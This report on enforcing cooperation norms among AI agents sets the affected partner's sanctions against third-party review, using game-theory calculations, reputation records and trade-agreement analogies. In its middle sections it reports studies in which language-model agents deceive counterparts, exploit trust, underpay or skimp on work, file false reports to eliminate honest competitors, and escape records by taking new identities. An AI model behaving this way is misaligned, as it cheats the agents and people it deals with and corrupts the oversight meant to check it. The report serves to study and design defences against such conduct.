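# Third-party review and enforcement by the affected partner: how to keep norms stable among agents

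## Who can enforce a norm, and what a third party adds

A norm is a standard of behaviour that agents in a group expect of one another and back with sanctions. Traders expect their partners to deliver what they promised, and fishers who share a lake expect each other to limit the catch. Those who fall short may lose business, standing or access. The partner harmed by the violation can impose that loss, and so can third parties who saw it or heard of it. Economists, sociologists and lawyers have long argued over how much each kind of enforcement achieves. The question is now a practical one because developers are building markets in which AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision) hire, pay and judge one another.

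Panther (1998), in *Non-Legal Sanctions*, a survey of the law-and-economics literature, records a dispute over whether a prescription is a norm by itself or only when a penalty is attached. Panther requires the penalty, as do Bendor and Swistak (2001) in *The Evolution of Norms*, a mathematical theory of why norms exist, and *NormGym* (2026), a test in which an AI agent has to infer the rules of an unfamiliar community by watching which acts draw a public penalty. The requirement makes sense when the question is what keeps a norm in force, since a rule that anyone can break without penalty needs no enforcer.

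### An example: 101 agents that trade services

Imagine 101 software agents that sell services to one another. When two of them trade, each promises the other a piece of work, and each can then deliver in full (cooperate) or deliver less than it promised (defect). Every time an agent trades, chance picks its partner from the other 100. The payoffs to an agent from one trade are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
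|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting by delivering short earns 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. An agent therefore gains 1 by cheating, whether it expects its partner to be honest or not. Two agents that reason this way end with 1 each when they could have had 2. Promises made beforehand do not help, because they don't change the payoffs.

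Only a consequence after the trade can change the incentive to violate the norm. A later loss of more than 1 removes that incentive if the loss is certain. If observers catch half of all violations, the loss must exceed 2.

Researchers already run experiments close to this simple example. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built an experimental market of 25 AI agents, five from each of five language models, that buy and sell work such as data analysis and document editing. The seller chooses how capable a model to use and how much effort to pay for. The buyer inspects the result without knowing its true score, must pay half of the agreed price, and decides how much of the other half to pay. The seller can therefore skimp on the work, and the buyer can underpay for it. Liu and colleagues report persistent friction over payment even though the trade creates value. *Paying for Honesty Without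 Knowing the Truth* (2026) also gives reason to expect language-model agents to exploit such opportunities. It collects findings that these agents deceive counterparts under pressure and exploit their trust when dishonesty has the higher payoff.

### The parties, the sanction and the stable norm

Suppose that agent 1 delivers less than it owes to agent 2. Agent 2 is the affected partner, or second party, because the violation reduced its payoff. The violation did not change the payoffs of the other 99 agents, so those that can learn of it are third parties. A third party is not necessarily disinterested, because it may gain if agent 1 is expelled, for instance by taking over agent 1's customers.

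A sanction is any response that makes a violation less profitable, such as a refusal to deal, a fine or expulsion. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, use the word more broadly, for any utterance or act that conveys approval or disapproval. In this report, a rebuke counts only if it leaves the violator worse off. Panther adds that the violator must hold something others can take away, such as the prospect of future trade. An agent with no deposit, no further business and no reputation to protect therefore can't be sanctioned. In direct enforcement, only the affected partner imposes sanctions.

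A norm is stable if it survives the arrival of a few agents that behave differently. Some of these newcomers violate the norm. Others, called second-order free riders, follow it but never give up any payoff to sanction violators. Bendor and Swistak show the damage second-order free riders do with an example that also works with the payoffs above. Suppose for now that each pair of agents keeps trading, and that another round follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. Nearly everyone plays tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. A few newcomers play the same way but open with a defection. A few others are lenient and retaliate only after two defections in a row.

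- Tit for tat, facing a newcomer that opens with a defection, falls into a feud. It earns 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, which adds up to 3δ/(1−δ²).
- The lenient agent overlooks the first offence and earns 0, 2, 2, 2 and so on, which adds up to 2δ/(1−δ).

The lenient strategy earns a larger total whenever δ exceeds one half, and against all other partners the two strategies earn the same. If agents copy whoever earned the most, leniency spreads and the readiness to punish disappears, even though punishment made opening with a defection unprofitable. A partner that defects every second round can then exploit a population of lenient agents, because it never defects twice in a row.

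### Four parts of third-party review

Third-party review is any arrangement in which third parties see, record, judge or sanction behaviour. These four activities often occur together, but each can occur without the others. For example, a server log may record behaviour that nobody ever judges. In a court, the judge rules on events they did not see, and others often carry out the sentence.

Existing systems for AI agents already divide the work of review and enforcement in different ways. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for agents that do business on the Ethereum blockchain, sets up public registries of identity, reputation and validation, and treats payment separately. Under ERC-8183, proposed in 2026, a client pays for a task in advance and an evaluator decides whether the money goes to the provider or back to the client, so the evaluator's decision also serves as the sanction. *Diagon*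 lets the experimenter choose separately whether a reputation is visible to everyone or only within a pair, and whether a third party or the buyer settles the payment.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) describes a similar division, in which the rules of an agent society fix which actions are permitted, what information is visible, how conflicts are adjudicated and what follows from a violation. These rules cover seeing, judging and sanctioning, but do not include recording as a separate function. Recording matters a great deal when partners change, because if agent 1 cheats and agent 3 meets it a week later, agent 3 was not there to see the cheating.

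It is useful to keep the parts distinct because one can fail while the others work. For example, all 99 bystanders may have a perfect record of what agent 1 did and still trade with it. Panther sees the difficulty as one of motivation, because an agent that sanctions on another's behalf usually gives up the benefits of dealing with someone who has done it no harm.

### Visible is not the same as answerable

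Behaviour is legible when an observer can see it and correctly classify it as compliance or violation. A public record makes that information available to every potential partner, but neither legibility nor a public record guarantees that a violator will face consequences.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation has a level (how good its ratings are) and a maturity (how much evidence supports them), both of which bring in business. At each point the agent can work honestly, or it can take a one-off gain from the business entrusted to it and start again from a penalised position, often under a new name. It stays honest if the income it would lose with its old reputation, plus the cost of starting over, outweighs the gain. On a blockchain a new identity is often cheap to create, so agent 57 can cheat and return the next day as agent 102,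 while the permanent record of its cheating stays with the old identity. A good reputation also makes cheating more tempting, because clients entrust more to an agent that has one. As a remedy, Gatta and colleagues consider a deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct, but they note that deposits also raise the cost of honest work.

The observer must also be accountable, meaning that it loses something if it misses, ignores or invents violations. Experiments in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) show what happens when observers face no such loss. Ye and Steinhardt placed language-model agents in three simulated settings: product marketing on social media, competing chatbot services, and a shared fishery. Half of the agents in each population were bad actors. In one version, Ye and Steinhardt had trained the bad actors on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to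 the settings. Any agent could report another, and under the simplest rule a single report removed its target.

The badly trained agents broke the norms and, in marketing and chatbot services, also filed false reports against compliant competitors. In those settings, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. The false reporters had little to lose by lying and could gain a competitor's market share. Checking each report before acting on it improved results in every setting, but an agent whose false report failed the check could file another in the next round. Performance was more robust when the system tracked each reporter's reliability and discounted its reports more steeply with each false one.

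The fishery came out differently, and the difference matters for what follows. There the same kind of badly trained agent reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest: overfishing by others depletes the stock on which the reporter also depends. In the terms used here, those reporters were affected parties. (Agents that had merely been told to win at all costs still filed false reports in the fishery at high rates, so a stake in the matter is no guarantee of honesty.)

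### The claim, and the case for leaving it to the partner

The claim to test is that norms become stable when an accountable observer, and not only the partner, can see and understand an agent's behaviour. Parts of this claim are common in writing on AI. For example, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists third-party evaluation, direct punishment and the spread of social signals among the mechanisms critical to stabilising norms that emerge among agents.

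The strongest theoretical support for third-party enforcement is a theorem of Bendor and Swistak. It covers repeated two-player games in which the players' choices affect each other and the future matters enough. In these games, no strategy that avoids randomising and responds only to what its own partner has done to it is stable under every process by which agents might revise their behaviour. For example, more lenient strategies can displace tit for tat. Bendor and Swistak also prove that some strategies that take account of how a partner treats others are stable under every such process, at least where the game allows an effective punishment. Stability under every process is a severe standard, however, and a norm that fails it may still last under the process that governs a particular population. The proof also concerns strategies that use information about third parties, and does not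 by itself show that a real observer will report truthfully. A stable norm is not necessarily a good one, since some of the stable norms in the theory leave everyone worse off than they need to be.

The opposing case is that the affected partner is well placed to enforce the norm, because agent 2 knows what agent 1 promised, received the work and bears the loss. It needs no reporting channel that a rival could abuse. It also tends to care more. In *Third-party punishment and social norms*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) found that victims punish violations much more heavily than bystanders do. Panther reports a model by Bendor and Mookherjee in which partners' sanctions are enough to sustain cooperation in very stable societies, third-party sanctions help at intermediate levels of stability, and only legal enforcement works where relationships are very unstable. Even at intermediate levels,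 third parties add nothing in that model if an agent's dealings with different partners are all alike and do not affect one another. Panther also cites Elinor Ostrom's field studies of shared resources such as fisheries and pastures, in which the users in successful groups did the monitoring themselves. A user who checks on the others learns whether complying is still worthwhile, a benefit that an outside inspector does not get.

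I read these results to mean that the affected partner is the natural first enforcer, and that a third party is worth adding only if its benefits justify the resources it uses.

Direct enforcement has weaknesses too. In *Diagon*, the buyer judges the work it pays for, so it can call good work poor to pay less. A partner's threat also deters only if the two are likely enough to meet again, and among the 101 agents, agent 2 has only a 1 in 100 chance that its next trade is with agent 1 again.

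Goeschl and Jarke point out that many real social dilemmas allow punishment by the affected partner or by a third party, but not both. Some norms have no single victim, so only a third party can enforce them. Nobody in particular is worse off when one citizen fails to vote, and one idle member of a large team barely affects any one colleague. AI agents can face such norms too. In one family of rules in *NormGym*, whether a move is allowed depends only on which cell of the map the agent enters, regardless of who is nearby.

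### The order of decisions

A designer of such an arrangement does best to start with the affected partner, because if direct enforcement is enough, any further mechanism is unnecessary and gives attackers another target. If it is not enough, the designer has to decide what other agents must know about past behaviour and what rule turns that knowledge into a good or bad reputation. Reputations are of no use if nobody acts on them, so the next question is whether observers will sanction violators even when doing so leaves them worse off, and, if not, whether to appoint a single enforcer. Either way, somebody can now make accusations, and the designer must decide the penalty for misusing that power. The designer then has to choose what to publish, because reports of violations also reach agents that have so far complied and may change what they do. The last step is to test the scheme with agents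 that try to break it, including some that follow the norm but leave the sanctioning to others.

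## When the affected partner can enforce the norm alone

An affected partner can enforce a norm alone if its response makes the violator lose at least as much as the violation gained. The size of that loss depends mostly on how often the two will meet again, and for the trading agents in the earlier example, we can calculate exactly how often they must meet.

### One fixed partner

Suppose first that agent 1 trades only with agent 2, with continuation probability δ. Agent 2 plays a trigger strategy, which means that it cooperates until its partner defects and then retaliates. In the harshest version, grim trigger, it never cooperates again. Agent 1 can compare two plans:

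- If it always cooperates, it earns 2 in every round, which gives an expected total of 2/(1−δ).
- If it cheats now, it earns 3 at once. Both agents defect from then on, so it earns 1 in each later round, and its expected total is 3 + δ/(1−δ).

Cheating therefore gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1−δ), so cheating has no net benefit if the agent expects at least one more round on average, which requires δ ≥ 1/2. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of the game theory, gives the general condition, which is that the one-off gain must be no larger than δ/(1−δ) times the loss per round. If cheating gained 4 instead of 1, δ would have to be at least 0.8.

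Tit for tat has the same threshold with these payoffs, although it resumes cooperation after the violator cooperates. An agent that cheats once and then cooperates earns 3 and then 0, instead of 2 in each round. It gains 1 now and loses 2 one round later, so it is no better off cheating if 2δ ≥ 1.

The threat is credible because defecting is agent 2's best reply to a partner it expects to defect. Agent 2 also has little reason to carry out the threat without cause, since it would also lose a profitable relationship. That safeguard is missing when the punisher keeps what it withholds, as buyers in *Diagon* do when they underpay.

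The derivation assumes that agent 2 notices every defection, that neither agent makes mistakes, that agent 1 cannot replace agent 2 with a stranger, and that neither knows which round is the last. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002) point out in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* that if the number of rounds is fixed in advance, the only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round. Both agents defect in the last round because no penalty can follow it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Panther describes a solution by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson. If each agent thinks the other might be the type that cooperates as long as its partner does, even a selfish agent gains by imitating that type until shortly before the end.

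### A hundred possible partners

In the market of 101 agents, a victim that retaliates alone can do so only when chance pairs it with the cheater again. With N agents, the probability of that is 1/(N−1) in each later trade, so the expected loss per later trade falls from 1 to 1/(N−1). Cheating does not pay if

δ/(1−δ) × 1/(N−1) ≥ 1, which is the same as δ ≥ (N−1)/N.

| Number of agents | Lowest δ at which the victim alone deters cheating | Further trades the agent must expect |
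|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.909 | 10 |
| 101 | 0.990 | 100 |
| 1,001 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

The number of further trades is easier to estimate than δ. An agent that expects 100 more trades with 100 possible partners will meet its victim once more on average, the same as the fixed pair needed. In Wolitzky's version of this condition, pairwise trigger strategies sustain cooperation if (1−δ)N is small, which in this example means no more than 1. They still sustain cooperation if a small enough share of the population always defects. With a public record that every partner consults, the threshold for δ would fall back to 1/2, as the next section explains.

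The general rule is that the gain from cheating must not exceed the expected number of further meetings with the victim, multiplied by the loss at each meeting. A designer can act on either factor without bringing in a third party. The simplest step is to give agents regular partners. Panther's survey contains several others:

- The buyer can pay the supplier more than the bare minimum, so that the supplier has more to lose. If agent 1 lost 5 at each meeting instead of 1, and cheating still gained only 1, the 101 agents would need to expect 20 further trades instead of 100.
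- An agent can hand its partner a hostage, meaning control over something that the agent values. The partner need not value it, and if it doesn't, it has no motive to seize the hostage from an honest agent.
- New partners can start with small trades and build up slowly. A cheater that leaves for a stranger then has to go through the slow start again, which makes leaving costly even if the stranger knows nothing about it.

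### When more punishers add nothing

A second punisher increases the penalty for cheating, but adds nothing to what the affected partner can enforce alone when an agent's dealings are all alike and separate. Bendor and Mookherjee (1990) derived this result in *Norms, third-party sanctions, and cooperation* for agents that deal with many partners at the same time.

Suppose agent 1 serves agents 2 and 3 on the same terms in every round. If only the victim punishes, agent 1 gains 1 by cheating agent 2 and loses 1 in every later round. If agent 3 also punishes, agent 1 loses 2 in every later round for cheating agent 2. But since it would lose both partners anyway, it may as well cheat both. It then gains 2 and loses 2 in every later round, so the threshold is still 1/2. Maggi (1999) explains the result this way in *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation*. Wolitzky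 traces the same logic to Bernheim and Whinston's work on firms that collude in several markets, and notes that it requires identical relationships, additive payoffs, and perfect observation of every action.

The result does not apply to the market of 101 agents, because agent 1 meets its partners one at a time. It cannot cheat all of them before any of them hears of it, so sanctions by the others add to what it loses by cheating. But many software services handle all their clients at once. If such a service can cut quality for everyone in the same hour, and its clients are similar, a shared blacklist may deter it no better than each client's own threat to leave.

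Third-party sanctions can help when an agent's relationships differ. Suppose that agent 1 gains 1 by cheating either partner, but would lose 3 a round if agent 2 stopped dealing with it and only 0.5 if agent 3 did. At δ = 1/2, agent 1 expects one further round. Agent 2 can deter it alone, because the loss of 3 exceeds the gain of 1, but agent 3 cannot. If both partners stop dealing with agent 1 whenever it cheats either of them, it gains at most 2 and loses 3.5, so it cheats neither. This works because agent 2 can impose a larger loss than it needs to protect itself, and the excess helps protect agent 3.

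The same numbers show why Bendor and Mookherjee found third parties useful mainly at intermediate levels of stability. When δ is at least 2/3, each partner can protect itself alone. When δ is between about 0.36 and 2/3, both are safe only if they punish together. Below 0.36, even joint punishment cannot protect both, so they need a stronger form of enforcement.

### Why partner enforcement can erode

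The calculations so far show whether a single agent gains by cheating. Bendor and Swistak's theorem is about whether agents stay ready to retaliate when they can change their strategies. The lenient agents described earlier showed one way this readiness can disappear. It can also disappear in a way that can't be seen as long as no one cheats.

In a population where each pair keeps trading and everyone plays tit for tat, a few agents might lose the ability to retaliate, perhaps because their operators simplified the code, and always cooperate. Nobody notices, because nobody is defecting. These agents earn exactly as much as the retaliators, so no pressure holds their number down, and it can grow by chance.

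Then a few agents arrive that always defect. Each of them earns 3 in every round against an unconditional cooperator, but only 3 once and 1 afterwards against a retaliator. At δ = 0.9, these defectors earn more than anyone else once unconditional cooperators make up more than about 44 per cent of the population. If agents copy whichever strategy earns most, defection spreads. Bendor and Swistak cite a simulation by Young and Foster with these three strategies, in which random drift eventually destroyed cooperation even when almost everyone had begun with tit for tat. However, a population that still has enough retaliators can recover from a single influx of defectors, because retaliators lose less to defectors than unconditional cooperators do.

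Tit for tat cannot prevent the drift, because an unconditional cooperator never wrongs a retaliator. Its fault is that it feeds defectors, and only a strategy that looks at how a partner treats others can respond to that. Bendor and Swistak's example of such a strategy is called conformity. It works as follows:

1. Everyone starts as a friend.
2. An agent stays a friend if it cooperates with all friends and defects against all foes.
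3. An agent that breaks either rule becomes a foe for good.

Under Conformity, any agent that treats a foe as a friend becomes a foe, so agents that keep cooperating with a defector become foes as soon as it appears. The same rule covers agents that fail to punish them, and so on at every further level. A rule that penalised only defectors and the agents that tolerate them would lose to a slightly laxer rule, whose followers avoid the losses from penalising the tolerant agents. Adding another level of punishment would leave the same weakness.

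Bendor and Swistak prove that players using a strategy this stable must never stop monitoring, exempt nobody, and punish failures to punish at every level. The strategy can still allow forgiveness. In the prisoner's dilemma, an offender can return to good standing by cooperating while others defect against it, once for each violation. In their standard example, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead of 3, 2, 1 and 0, such strategies can repel newcomers that make up nearly a third of the population if the future matters enough.

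How much the theorem should worry a designer depends on which definition of stability the population has to meet. Bendor and Swistak call a strategy uniformly stable if, once it is common enough, no other strategy earns more, whatever mixture of newcomers arrives. That is equivalent to saying that it does not lose ground under any process in which higher-earning strategies spread faster. Weaker definitions allow more:

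- **Nash equilibrium.** This requires only that no agent gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Two agents playing tit for tat meet it if δ is high enough. Bendor and Mookherjee used this standard and found that a norm needs only one level of sanctions, with no penalties for agents that fail to punish.
- **Stability under some processes.** If agents care enough about doing what most others do, and less about payoffs, tit for tat can last.
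- **Stability with constant errors.** If every agent sometimes defects by mistake, hidden differences between strategies come to light, and some strategies that respond only to their own partner become uniformly stable. This is little comfort, because the example Bendor and Swistak give is permanent defection. With rare errors, tit for tat is still unstable against the lenient and suspicious newcomers described earlier.

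Even conformity cannot remove unconditional cooperators before a defector exposes them. They could take over by chance during a long period without defectors, though Bendor and Swistak consider this unlikely. The theorem therefore matters most where operators regularly replace their agents with copies of the highest earner. The weaker definitions are more accurate where agents run unchanged for months or where their makers fix how they retaliate.

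### How direct enforcement fails, and how to recognise it

Rare meetings are the most obvious cause of failure, and the table above shows how quickly they become a problem as the population grows. The pattern is easy to see in trading data, where agents treat their regular partners well and cheat those they are unlikely to see again. In that case the partner's threat works between agents who meet regularly, and a designer may only need to make pairs meet more often.

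Direct enforcement also breaks down when a violation harms many agents a little. Suppose an agent gains 1 by overloading a shared server, and each of 100 others loses 0.02. Together the others lose 2, but none of them will give up a trade worth 2 to punish a loss of 0.02. They might agree that everyone will cut back whenever the server slows down, but Wolitzky shows why such collective punishment is weak in a large group. If the signal is noisy, one agent's conduct almost never determines whether the punishment is triggered, and the patience needed to deter cheating grows almost exponentially with the number of agents. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) note a similar limit in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*: in existing evolutionary models, altruistic cooperation among non-relatives is stable only in small groups. A sign of this problem is a shared resource that gets worse while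 hardly anyone complains about a particular agent.

A victim may also fail to notice the violation. If agent 2 detects cheating with probability q and never raises a false alarm, the cheater's expected loss is multiplied by q, and the threshold for a fixed pair rises from 1/2 to 1/(1+q). At q = 1/2, the threshold is 2/3, and an agent among the 101 would have to expect 200 further trades instead of 100. Some qualities are hard for any single buyer to judge. Panther gives the example of reliability, since a product that fails occasionally may work perfectly for a buyer who tries it once. A designer can find this problem by auditing a random sample of jobs and counting the violations that buyers did not report.

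A third party can help the affected partner detect violations without also punishing them. Maggi describes earlier models of trade agreements in which an international body investigates a dispute and helps the affected country tell a real violation from a mistaken impression. If the violation is real, the country retaliates on its own. Among software agents, an inspector who reports only to the buyer could play the same role as the international body.

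An affected partner may be too weak to enforce the norm alone, even if it can offer side payments. Maggi models three countries, each of which imports from one neighbour and exports to the other. In the extreme case, a country that only imports from its neighbour gains from a tariff war with it, so the neighbour cannot deter it by threatening one. Direct enforcement then supports no trade liberalisation, while sanctions by the third country can support some. Side payments reduce this difference by letting the weaker country pay the stronger one to keep its tariffs low. But the largest payment the weaker country would be willing to make is too small to secure tariffs as low as those that third-party sanctions can sustain.

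In Maggi's model, third parties need to punish only violations by strong countries against weak ones, and beyond a certain point harsher sanctions bring no further benefit. If punishing costs third parties slightly more than it costs the victim, and monitoring is slightly imperfect, the best sanction is the mildest one that deters violations.

The historical evidence for this mechanism is suggestive at best. In 1951 the United States imposed illegal quotas on dairy products that came mostly from the Netherlands, and the other members of the trade agreement threatened severe joint sanctions. Maggi also notes that members had never openly carried out such sanctions, but argues that the threat may have been enough. However, the historical record can't show whether an unused threat deterred anyone.

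Fear of retaliation can also keep a victim from complaining. Wolitzky reports a study by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels of trades on the auction site eBay in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers tended to rate buyers shortly after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. This pattern suggests that sellers were retaliating, and a cheated buyer had reason to expect it. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers bad ratings. Among software agents, violations concentrated on small or dependent partners would be a sign that victims are too weak to enforce the norm. If victims feared reprisal, they would stop complaining when the other side could respond.

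Finally, a mistake can set off repeated retaliation. If one of two tit-for-tat agents defects by accident, each then copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting. Their average payoff drops from 2 to 1.5 until another mistake interrupts the pattern. Two grim-trigger agents do worse, because they never return to cooperation after a mistake. If each errs in 1 per cent of its moves, their cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average.

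Some forgiveness solves most of the problem of feuds. If an agent overlooks a random share of defections, a cheater can't predict which ones will go unpunished. With the payoffs used here and δ = 0.9, the agent can forgive up to about 44 per cent of defections before its partner gains by cheating. Feuds are easy to recognise in a log because they follow a long period of cooperation and a single lapse, after which the two agents' defections alternate or continue without a break.

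### A checklist for doing without a third party

A designer can leave enforcement to the affected partner if all of the following conditions hold. If only one fails, a narrow fix may be enough, such as regular partners, a hostage or an inspector.

1. Every violation has an identifiable victim, and the harm to that victim is large enough to make retaliation worthwhile.
2. Victims notice violations. A random audit finds few that they missed, and few false alarms.
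3. The gain from cheating is no larger than the expected number of further meetings with the victim, times the chance of detection, times the loss at each meeting. The calculation uses the most tempting trade an agent will face, because an average trade would hide the risk.
4. The same inequality holds for the weakest partner in the population, and that partner can retaliate without fear of reprisal.
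5. Agents do not know which trade will be their last, and a cheater cannot cheaply change its name or find a new partner on equally good terms.
6. Cooperation resumes after an accidental defection. The designer can check this by inserting a few errors on purpose.
7. Agents keep their readiness to retaliate. Since this readiness is invisible while everyone cooperates, the designer has to plant an occasional defector and see whether its partners respond.

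## What others must know before they can enforce the norm

In the market of 101 agents, a violator makes nearly all of its later trades with agents it has never harmed. If those agents knew about the violation, they could impose the loss that the victim cannot.

### What a public record changes

Suppose the market has a public list of violators, and every agent looks up its partner before a trade. An agent defects against a listed partner, who expects this and defects too. A violator then earns 1 instead of 2 in every later trade. A cheater in a fixed pair faces the same loss, so the threshold is also the same, δ ≥ 1/2, however many agents there are.

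Real records omit some violations, which weakens the penalty just as a victim's failure to notice a violation does. If a violation reaches the list with probability q, the threshold is therefore δ ≥ 1/(1+q).

| Chance that a violation reaches the record (q) | Lowest δ that deters cheating | Further trades the agent must expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 10 |
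| 0.01 | 0.990 | 100 |

The threshold in the last row also applies to a victim who retaliates alone among 101 agents. In a market of that size, a record that misses 99 of every 100 violations is no better than no record. More generally, a record deters more than the victim alone only if q is greater than 1/(N−1), where N is the number of agents.

False entries do more damage than missing ones. If an honest trade produces a false entry with probability f, and few agents are on the list at any time, the threshold becomes δ ≥ 1/(1+q−2f). The error counts twice because honest agents now risk the same penalty as cheats, and because they expect to keep their good standing for less time and so have less to lose. With q = 0.5, false entries in 5 per cent of honest trades raise the threshold from 0.67 to 0.71, the same increase as missing another 10 violations in every 100.

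These thresholds assume that agents consult the record and act on it, and that defecting against a listed violator does not get an agent listed too. Whether it does depends on the rule for judging actions.

### How little the record needs to contain

Agents do not need to know their partners' full history to enforce a norm. Kandori proved in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that a community of patient agents can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, and the community updates the labels systematically. An agent only needs to see its partner's current label and be able to trust that it was updated correctly.

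A label can be a single yes or no. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies a market in which each payoff is 1 lower than in the example here. Under one of its rules, an agent cooperates with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the previous round, and defects against anyone who broke it. An agent that cheats gains 1. To regain its standing, it must cooperate in the next round while its partner defects, which lowers its payoff by 2. The threshold is again δ ≥ 1/2. Even if agents err in 1 per cent of their moves, they earn at least 1.98 per trade on average, out of a possible 2, when δ is above 0.7.

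More detailed records can weaken enforcement, as a result by Bhaskar and Thomas in Wolitzky's survey shows. A lender decides whether to make a loan, and the borrower then decides whether to repay. Suppose the lender can see the date of every default in the last 12 months. A borrower whose only default is 12 months old is about to have a clean record, so it has as much reason to repay as anyone else, and the lender lends. This shortens the exclusion from borrowing to 11 months. The same reasoning cuts it to 10, and so on until no penalty is left. Lending recovers if the record shows only whether the borrower defaulted in the last 12 months, because lenders then cannot identify the borrowers whose exclusion is about to end.

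### Enforcement without any record

Kandori also showed that cooperation is possible when agents know only their own experience. Each agent cooperates until a partner defects against it, then defects against everyone. Defection spreads from the victim of a violation to its next partner, then to that partner's next partner, and eventually reaches the original violator.

Distrust spreads quickly because the number of distrustful agents at first almost doubles each round. By a rough calculation, if each of the 101 agents trades once a round, about half are defecting five rounds after the violation and nearly all after eight. The threshold for δ is then about 0.9, compared with 0.99 when only the victim punishes and 0.5 with a perfect record.

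However, an accidental defection sets off the same process. If agents err in 1 per cent of their moves, a population of 101 makes about one mistake per round, and cooperation is gone within about ten rounds. The same error rate did almost no harm under the one-bit label, because the label penalises only the agent that made the mistake, whereas spreading distrust punishes everybody. Kandori thought this fragility might be the main reason such norms are rarely observed.

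Ellison found a partial remedy in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). If agents occasionally return to cooperation together, for instance on a random signal they can all see, the system survives a small rate of independent errors, but not an agent that always defects. Ellison thought this limit was more important in practice than occasional errors.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, studied agents who cannot recognise one another and who each have a small, independent chance of being a type that always defects. They proved that as the population grows, cooperation vanishes under any strategy, however patient the agents are. Nobody can single out a defector, so an agent who defects risks only a slightly lower general level of cooperation. In a large population where the number of defectors is uncertain, one more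 makes almost no difference to that level.

One solution is to split the population into groups. In one model, the best group size is on the order of one divided by the share of bad agents, so if 1 agent in 100 is bad, a group should have roughly 100 members.

Even when agents can recognise each other, each agent learns only what its current partner did in that round, so it needs about as many rounds as there are agents to learn about all of them. Wolitzky reports that cooperation therefore still fails when (1−δ)N is large, just as it does when only victims retaliate.

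Agents who exchange blacklists before each trade can sustain cooperation when (1−δ) log N is small, a much weaker requirement than without communication. If the number of agents who have heard of a violation doubles each round, the news reaches 101 agents in 7 rounds and a million in 20. The blacklist also identifies the offender, so the others can keep trading with each other.

Agents must still be willing to pass on what they know. Ali and Miller, whose work Wolitzky also describes, find that temporary ostracism can give agents a reason to report one another's standing truthfully, while permanent ostracism cannot. For a designer without a central record, shared blacklists with expiring entries are therefore a better choice than lifelong bans or no information sharing.

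### An institution that only informs

An organisation can supply this information without any power to punish. Maggi's model of trade agreements, which the last section used to show how third parties protect weak countries, is mainly about one such organisation, the World Trade Organization. Maggi compares a world in which each country knows only how its own partners have treated it with one in which an institution informs everyone of every violation, honestly and without delay. The countries do all the punishing in both worlds, so any gain must come from third countries knowing whom to punish. The gain exists only where trading partners have unequal power, and if informing everyone costs more than informing the victim, the inequality must be large enough for the gain to cover the extra cost.

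Much of the institution's work is verification. Anyone can look up a tariff, but an outsider can't easily see whether a safety requirement is a disguised trade barrier. Trade agreements also let a country raise a tariff if a sudden surge of imports threatens one of its industries. Other countries can see the higher tariff without knowing whether the surge was real. In this report's terms, the act is visible but not legible until the institution verifies the reason for it.

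A government could try to block the investigation. Maggi's analysis suggests that this does not weaken enforcement as long as the institution can publicise the refusal, because third countries can then punish the refusal itself as a violation. Similarly, if an agent in a market for AI agents refuses to show its logs in a dispute, the market could record the refusal even though it cannot establish what happened.

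Economists have given a similar account of medieval trade, in which private judges at fairs spread information about merchants. The best-known case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean. They entrusted goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily keep some of the proceeds. According to the economist Avner Greif, the traders formed a coalition that shared news about dishonest agents and jointly refused to deal with them, and the courts played little part.

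Edwards and Ogilvie reject this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They argue that none of the examples offered as evidence shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce agency agreements. But they accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates, which contributed to informal enforcement.

Greif answered an early version of Edwards and Ogilvie's argument in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008). He maintains that the law played only a marginal role in solving agency problems in long-distance trade, and objects that they repeatedly cite legal actions unrelated to such trade. He bases his reply on a quantitative analysis of all the available primary sources and calls their evidence anecdotal.

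Both sides of the debate over the Maghribi traders accept that reputation had some effect among traders who knew each other. They disagree about whether it worked through an exclusive group that punished collectively, and about how much the courts contributed. The case is therefore weak evidence that shared information can replace legal enforcement, although Greif's theory of how it could do so does not depend on the history.

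### What a new name must cost

A record attaches to a name, so a violator that can change its name can escape its record. Wolitzky points out that an established agent can never be worse off than a newcomer, because it can always become one. No sanction based on reputation can therefore hurt an agent more than taking a new name would, counting both the price of the name and any disadvantage that newcomers face.

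Suppose the record is perfect and another trade follows each one with probability δ = 0.9. A violator that keeps its name loses 1 in each of the 9 further trades it can expect. If new names are free and agents welcome newcomers, it loses nothing, because it can cheat every partner under a new name. If a new name costs K, the violator pays K only when another trade follows, so cheating is unprofitable if δK ≥ 1, which means K must be at least 1.11. If only half of all violations reach the record, the agent replaces its name only when it is caught, and K must be at least 2.22.

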